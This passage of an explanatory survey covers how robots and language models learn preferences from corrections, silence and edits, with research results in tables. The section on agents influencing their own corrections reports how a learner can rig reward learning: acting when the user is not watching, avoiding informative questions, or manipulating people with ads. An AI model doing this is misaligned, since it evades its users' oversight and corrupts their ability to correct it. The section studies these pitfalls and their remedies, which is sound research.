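The observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and infer from his confident look that his cards are better. Different calculations would lead her to the same action. To tell them apart, the observer has to know what each part of the calculation represents, which is difficult to work out for a human brain.

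A robot could also test the user. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The option then seems to succeed 70% of the time, so the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer cannot tell these two users apart, however many choices it sees.

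Confirmation bias makes people discount failures more when they are more confident. The observer can detect this bias by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. The test can miss a fixed bias. For example, someone whose only error is mistaking successes for failures sees a forced failure just as an unbiased user does. At the cupboard, the test would also require breaking jars on purpose.

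### What silence means

A robot that learns only from explicit corrections can keep making mistakes forever. Suppose the user would rather have the door closed than the cupboard emptied, but misjudges one action in ten. If the robot closes the door 100 times, the user will mistakenly tell it about ten times that it should have emptied the cupboard. The robot ignores the roughly 90 times the user correctly said nothing, so all its evidence favors emptying the cupboard.

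The robot would switch to emptying the cupboard after the first few corrections, and the user would then correct it nine times out of ten until it switched back. The numbers of corrections in each direction would stay roughly equal, so the robot would keep switching and would empty the cupboard about a tenth of the time, however long it worked for this user.

The robot can solve this by counting silences if it knows how often the user lets a mistake pass. The table adapts Loftin and colleagues' model to a user who only gives corrections and has a 10% chance of misjudging each action. It compares the robot's two hypotheses, that its action was right and that it was wrong.

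| Chance that the user lets an apparent mistake pass | Chance of silence after a right action | Chance of silence after a wrong action | One silence multiplies the odds that the action was right by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 1 (not watching) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot can learn more from an attentive user's silence than from a correction. If the user would have mentioned any better action, silence means the robot's action was the best available, whereas a correction may show only that one action was better than another.

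This reasoning has two weak points. Inattention comes in long stretches, so ten silences while the user is on holiday are no better evidence than one. The user may also be indifferent, or may not think a small improvement is worth mentioning. Silence then shows only that the robot's action wasn't much worse than the best alternative, which is still useful because it limits the regret.

Loftin and colleagues found that trainers who could both reward and punish differed in when they said nothing. They classified trainers by whether they responded more than half the time to right actions and to wrong ones:

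| Strategy | Responds to right actions | Responds to wrong actions | Trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | usually | usually | 93 |
| Reward-focused | usually | rarely | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | rarely | usually | 6 |
| Inactive | rarely | rarely | 3 |

(The counts add up to more than the 169 people in the two studies, so some people may appear more than once.)

Silence suggests that an action was wrong if the trainer mainly rewards good actions, and right if the trainer mainly punishes bad ones. A user who gives only corrections behaves like the second kind of trainer, but very few people chose that strategy when they could also give praise. If users can also praise the robot, it shouldn't assume that silence means approval.

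Loftin and colleagues tested learning methods on people who trained an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. The dog had to learn which of four directions to run in for each of twelve places where a rat could appear. One method, SABL, treats feedback as a message from a trainer with a known strategy. It reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that treated feedback as numbers.

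The other method, I-SABL, also infers the trainer's strategy. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in some situation, I-SABL can check whether the trainer tends to stay silent after right actions or after wrong ones. In a separate study with amateur dog trainers, I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. With corrections alone, the robot would have to repeat a mistake and observe the user's reaction to estimate how often they let mistakes pass.

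Silence is harder to interpret when there are several best ways to do a task. In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) asked ten graduate students to give an agent positive or negative feedback on two small grids. On one grid, the two best routes looked identical, and nobody preferred either. On the other, one of the best routes ran past some pits. Six students preferred the safer route, and four had no preference.

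If one of the six says "You should have gone the other way", a robot that never slips will wrongly conclude that the route past the pits is worse for reaching the goal. But the correction may be good advice for a robot that is still learning and sometimes tries random moves.

Sahni and colleagues also simulated different types of teacher, including one that praised a single best path and said nothing elsewhere, so its silence didn't mean the agent had done anything wrong. Praising only one path sometimes helped. On the grid with pits, a teacher who praised only the riskier policy got the agent to near-optimal results after about 109 attempts, compared with 177 for a teacher who praised every best policy. But on a larger version of the other grid, praising only one path was the slowest strategy.

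### An agent that influences its own corrections

A robot that acts while it learns can affect which corrections it gets. Suppose it treats a correction as showing what the user wants, and treats silence as approval even when nobody is watching. The user wants a tidy cupboard, and the robot can predict that they would object to a closed door. The robot is considering two reward functions. One gives 10 for a closed door and nothing for a tidy cupboard, and the other gives 6 for a tidy cupboard and nothing for a closed door. Waiting until the user leaves reduces the reward by 1 under both.

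| What the robot does | What it learns that the user wants | Score if closed doors are right | Score if tidy cupboards are right | Score by what it learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the door in front of the user | a tidy cupboard | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorts in front of the user | a tidy cupboard | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Waits for the user to leave, then closes the door | a closed door | 9 | −1 | 9 |

If the robot maximises the score in the last column, it waits for the user to leave. Under both reward functions, waiting is worse than closing the door immediately, but it leads the robot to learn the reward function that is easier to satisfy.

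Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that a learning process should have. Let P(R | h) be the probability that the process assigns to reward function R after a complete history h. The average reward function after h weights each R by P(R | h). The process is *unriggable* if the expected value of this average is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and *riggable* otherwise. The learning process in the cupboard example is riggable because the robot decides what it learns by choosing when to act.

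A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions can only help it discover those facts. Otherwise it is *influenceable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. For example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally wants its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to want the other side to win. It is still equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose to want the other side to win, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

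The best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of reward, as the robot did by waiting. Any riggable process leads to such a loss under some relabelling of its reward functions. Only an uninfluenceable process rules out manipulation altogether, but if the set of possible environments is large enough, an unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same best behaviour.

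Armstrong and colleagues demonstrate these problems on a grid where an agent can ask its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. The banker's reward is 10, the doctor's is 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking them and became a banker. It calculated a score of 4.9 for this, because it still treated both careers as equally likely to be right, but its true score was −0.1. When it knew that its mother would say "banker", it walked over to ask her anyway, which reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5.

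Their remedy is to have the agent use the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. In the experiments, the default was to ask the mother. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent went straight for the doctor's reward and scored 0.9. At the cupboard, the robot could predict what the user would have said if it had closed the door in front of them. It would then gain nothing by waiting for them to leave, but its prediction would have to be correct.

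The robot could also treat the user's preferences as a fixed fact and every reaction as evidence about them. If it closes the door when nobody is watching, the last row of the silence table applies, and the robot learns nothing. Treating preferences this way makes the learning process uninfluenceable as long as they really are fixed.

But an agent may be able to change what people do or want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They say that an agent *overrides* someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves that function badly. Detecting this requires already knowing the person's reward function, which behaviour alone can't reveal.

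Uninfluenceable learning also makes it harder for people to change their minds about how the agent should learn. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running, so its designers have to settle much in advance, including what counts as asking a parent. At the cupboard, the designers would have to define who the user is and what counts as a correction. Letting the user fix a mistake in these definitions later, by telling the robot to interpret corrections differently, would give the robot a way to influence what it learns.

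## How well has corrective feedback worked in practice?

Most experiments on learning from corrections use a program to simulate the user. The experimenters know exactly which values the program simulates, so they can measure how far the agent falls short of them. But a simulated user makes only the kinds of mistakes that its designers programmed, and the few studies with people are small.

### Training a robot at the checkout

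In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) had people teach two robots how to move objects. A Baxter robot handled groceries at a checkout, and a PR2 did household chores such as pouring water. The shortest path is often the wrong one in these tasks, because it could swing a knife past someone's face or carry a heavy box over a glass table.

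For each task, the robot planned and ranked several movements, which the user watched in a simulator. The user could then pick a lower-ranked movement that was better than the top one, or fix a bad point on the path. Users fixed points on Baxter by moving the robot's arm by hand, and on the PR2 by dragging a marker on a screen. The robot updated its weights with a version of the preference perceptron and never received a score.

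Five students trained Baxter and two trained the PR2, on ten tasks of varying difficulty. For each task, they picked a better movement three times and fixed the path twice, on average, before they were satisfied. This took Baxter's users about five and a half minutes, or roughly a minute per correction. After about five corrections, users rated the robot higher than a program trained on an expert's ratings.

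The students also rated the movements that other students had taught. Two of Baxter's five users rated these higher than the movements they had taught themselves, so the study provides little evidence that the robot learned anything specific to each person.

In a larger test, experts rated 3,400 movements from one to five. The table shows the rating of each method's top choice as a share of the best available rating, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

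| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Plans a path without considering the task | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Follows hand-written rules | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Treats each correction as the best movement | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Treats each correction as a better movement | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The last two rows support interpreting a correction as "better" instead of "best". Jain and colleagues think the method that used the "best" interpretation did badly because it collected more and more contradictory examples. However, the two methods also use different training procedures, which could explain some of the gap.

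This is a fairly close match for a deterministic environment without numeric rewards. The user sees each movement from start to finish, so they don't have to guess what will follow. The main difference is that they correct a complete movement instead of one action.

### When the teacher stops correcting

Schmittle and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on a small simulated racecar that had to follow a set path through three houses. At each step, the car chose one of 64 short routes. A different programmed teacher supervised it in each house. One was designed to teach it to avoid doors, another to avoid stairs and keep to the right, and the third to avoid chairs and stairs.

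The teachers gave feedback in three ways: naming the best of the 64 routes, choosing between the car's route and a random one, or making a general remark such as "avoid doors". The car consistently needed the fewest corrections when the teacher named the best route. Neither of the other two kinds was clearly better than the other. A program can find the best of 64 routes instantly, but a person might only notice one that is better than the car's.

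A teacher corrected the car only when its choice was worse than the best one by more than a set threshold. When the threshold was high, the teacher in the third house stopped correcting the car while it was still ignoring the stairs and chairs. The car learned nothing from silence, so it could not improve after that. Lower thresholds led to better driving but required more corrections.

MILE, a more recent method, does use silence. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes how it models a person who can take control of a robot at any time. The person compares the action b that they would take with the action a that they expect from the robot. For a single pair of actions, the probability that they step in is

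Φ(Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) − c)

where c is the effort of stepping in and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Suppose that b is better than a by 1. If stepping in takes no effort, the person does so 84% of the time. If c is 2, they do so only 16% of the time, and their silence says much less about whether the robot was right. The formula uses the action the person *expects*, so it also allows for someone who steps in because they misjudged what the robot was about to do.

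Bıyık also reports that robots learned almost twice as fast from spoken-style comments, such as a request for larger slices of a dessert, as from comparisons of two movements. Speed here means elapsed time, and the gain comes mainly from the user having to watch only one movement before commenting. The user also chooses what to comment on, which shows the robot what they care about.

### Corrections combined with a reward

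Designers can often write down a rough numeric reward, called a *proxy reward*, even if they can't specify exactly what they want. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, trained agents on a proxy reward and corrections together. The agent shows a labeller a short stretch of its behaviour, and the labeller can name a better action for one of the steps. The agent treats the named action as the best one, adjusting its value estimates so that this action beats every other action in that state by a fixed margin. Training on the proxy reward then spreads the effect of the correction to other states.

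In the main experiments, the labeller was a program that had already learned the task, and it corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps. The tasks included Atari video games, where the proxy reward showed whether the game's score had gone up or down but not by how much. The table gives average scores for four of the games under the larger of two limits on corrections.

| Game | Reward only | Corrections only | Both | Labeller |
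|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2 | 25 | 62 | 66 |
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,774 | 3,052 | 3,188 | 3,540 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, corrections alone did almost as well as corrections and reward together. In Hero, the reward was more useful than the corrections. In Boxing, neither corrections nor reward alone came close to the labeller's score. Agents that learned only from corrections scored below the labeller in all four games, which isn't surprising given that they received corrections on so few steps. The combined method still performed well when up to about a quarter of the corrections were random actions.

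Jiang and colleagues then collected 500 corrections from people for each of two tasks. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent that used both signals scored 7.83 on average, compared with −11.26 for one that only imitated the corrections. In a driving simulator, the agent that used both signals crashed in 22% of runs, compared with 41% for the imitator. From people's corrections, the Pong agent also learned to hit the ball with more of the paddle, as a human player would, whereas the programmed labeller tended to use the corner. The score doesn't measure this difference.

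*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) requires even less of the user, who only has to say which way the action should change, for example "more to the left". A user who sees a robot heading too close to a wall may not know the best angle, but can easily say which way to turn. A neural network learns to predict these hints and uses them to shift the robot's proposed actions.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal, had to walk to a goal without hitting anything. It received a reward only for reaching the goal and a penalty for a collision, and it learned almost nothing from these alone. With 350 to 500 hints from a program, it began to learn. Judgments of whether an action was good or bad also worked, but the robot needed almost ten times as many. It needed only 50 to 100 demonstrations. However, steering the robot towards the goal during training worked about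 as well as the demonstrations, so the task was not a very demanding test of any kind of feedback.

For tests on a real ANYmal robot, the researchers gave 500 hints themselves in under 40 minutes, about one every five seconds. They trained the robot in simulation and then sent it through real obstacle courses, which it completed with few collisions and some minor scrapes. They describe these runs but don't give success rates.

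A separate simulation tested a preference unrelated to reaching the goal. The robot originally passed obstacles on the left and right equally often. After about 500 hints, it passed them on the teacher's preferred side 96% of the time and reached the goal as often as before.

Both methods keep a numeric reward, so their results show that corrections are a useful addition to that reward, but not that they could replace it. Their task definitions also allow actions to have random results.

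### Editing a text

Editing comes closer to a deterministic choice. If a language model drafts an email and the user changes "Dear Sir" to "Hi Tom", the result is exactly the edited email. In the triple (s, a, b), the state s is the request, the action taken a is the draft, and the better action b is the edited version. Both versions are complete, so the user can compare them without imagining a continuation. The model chooses its words partly at random, but this affects which action it takes, not the result of that action. The outcome is uncertain only if the user is thinking about how Tom will reply.

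Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) extended coactive learning to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. Their method treats each edited text as better than the draft, and the user never gives a score. They compared it with the more common training method, in which the model writes two answers and the user picks one.

The simulated user in these experiments was another language model, already trained for the task. In the main comparison, it wrote up to five alternatives to each draft and returned the one that was the smallest improvement. In a second version, it returned its best alternative even if the draft was better, so some corrections made the text worse. GPT-4 then judged how often answers from the model trained on the corrections beat those from the original model.

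| Task | Small improvements | Some corrections for the worse | Choice between two drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| Helpful answers | 59% | 59% | 54% |

Corrections that made responses worse did surprisingly little damage. As the model improved, its responses became harder for the simulated user to improve, and the share of corrections that made them worse rose to over 35% for summaries and over 45% for helpful answers. In another test, the simulated user rewrote only the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each summary, and the model still improved.

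The comparison with choosing between two drafts slightly favours corrections, because each correction showed the model a text by a better writer. Tucker and colleagues regard this as a real advantage of the method, since a user who edits a draft also shows the model better writing. But the training used tens of thousands of corrections, and a household user might not give that many in a lifetime, so personalising a model for one user would require a method that learns from far fewer.

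### Is an edited text better or best?

A user's edit to a model's draft is also ambiguous, since the edited text could be the best answer or only better than the draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) tested both interpretations. A model can imitate the edited text under the first interpretation, or learn to prefer it to the draft under the second.

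They also discuss training the model to minimise the number of changes. The user doesn't have to supply this number, but it is a poor measure of how much they care. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny edit that may matter more than rewriting a paragraph. They analysed this kind of training mathematically but didn't try it.

In the experiments, a small language model wrote summaries and emails, and a larger one, acting as the user, edited them according to a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A thorough user fixed everything on the list, while a partial user fixed only some of it each time. After training on edits from one of these users, the small model wrote 200 new texts for the thorough user. The table shows how much that user still had to change, relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

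| Training method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edit is best | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edit is better | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switches between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, imitating the user's edits worked well if the user had fixed everything, but barely helped if they hadn't. This is expected, since a partly corrected text is a bad example to copy.

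On the thorough user's summaries, the cautious interpretation, that an edited text is merely better than the draft, gave worse results than no training at all. Training on comparisons only teaches the model to favour the edited text over the draft, and the model can do this while also becoming more likely to write some third, bad text. Models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space, and the experimenters had to trim the repetitions. The cautious interpretation is still the safer conclusion to draw from an edit, but a model may also need good examples to imitate.

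Combining the two interpretations during training gave the best summaries, but it hardly helped with emails when the edits came from the partial user. The last method tries out the trained models and increasingly uses whichever one the user edits least. It was never the best, but its largest gap from the best result was smaller than any other method's.

### Follow-up messages and tools

Many users correct a draft by replying "That's too formal" or "You should have asked me for the date first", and never edit it themselves. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a way to train on these replies without scores, preference labels or a separate reward model. For each exchange, the method compares the model's original answer with what the model would have done, given the same conversation, if it had already seen the user's next message. The model then learns from the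 difference. This is called *self-distillation* because the model is its own teacher.

If the user complains without naming the better action, the model has to work out what that action was, and any misunderstanding becomes part of its training. A reply such as "Now make it shorter" is harder to interpret, because the user may have wanted the long version first. A model that treats every such request as a criticism of its last answer would learn to write answers that are too short.

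Follow-up messages are also a natural way to correct an agent that uses tools, for example to search the web or make bookings. But the results of its actions are often uncertain. A website may change its prices, a server may fail, or another customer may take the last seat. If the agent books a flight that is later cancelled, and the user writes, "You should have booked the train," the agent again has to work out whether its decision was bad or just unlucky. The user also doesn't know whether the train would have been on time.

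Some tool use is deterministic, or nearly so. If an agent changes a file in an isolated copy of a project, its developers can restore the old version, try the action the user named, and compare the two results. They can't do this after an agent cancels a flight. A conversation isn't fully deterministic either if the state includes the user's next message, because the model's answer doesn't determine what the user will write.

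### Do the learned preferences hold in new situations?

Most of these experiments measure how well an agent performs a task, by its score in a game, how often it reaches a goal, or how much a user has to edit. As in the cupboard of jars example, an agent can do well at its usual task without knowing what the user would want if that task became impossible. A few of the experiments test what happens when something changes.

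Jain and colleagues trained a robot on some tasks, then tested it on others with a different object, a different arrangement of the surroundings, or both. It ranked movements better from the start than a robot with no training, so some of what it had learned carried over. Tasks where both changed were harder than tasks where only one did. The robot was helped by a list of each object's properties, such as "fragile" or "sharp". For example, a robot that has learned to keep a laptop away from water can do the same with other electronic devices if it is told which objects are electronic.

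*CueLearner* also tested whether new hints could help the four-legged robot adapt to changes. When the experimenters turned its distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 hints brought it back to 82%. In a building with narrow corridors and doorways, the robot succeeded in 68% of runs without hints, but in only 61% when it could use them to change direction freely, and its collision rate rose from 4% to 21%. A route-planning program that changed the robot's direction directly succeeded in 93% of runs. The robot's goal hadn't changed, so this wasn't a mistake about what the user wanted. Schiavi and colleagues conclude that their method suits small adjustments but not large changes in behaviour.

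Misra and colleagues replaced the simulated user with a different language model that had the same hidden preferences, and the methods' relative performance changed little. This shows that the training didn't depend on one editor's habits, though the test didn't vary the preferences themselves. Some of the model's failures show that it had learned to write in a style that some users wanted, but not always when to use it. It summarised one article as questions and answers when the hidden preferences were for foreshadowing and emojis, and wrote plain prose about another when they were for questions and answers.

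Experimenters know all of a programmed teacher's preferences, so they could easily run a more direct test. They could train the racecar until its teacher had nothing left to correct, block the route the car would have taken, and check whether the car's second choice matched the teacher's.
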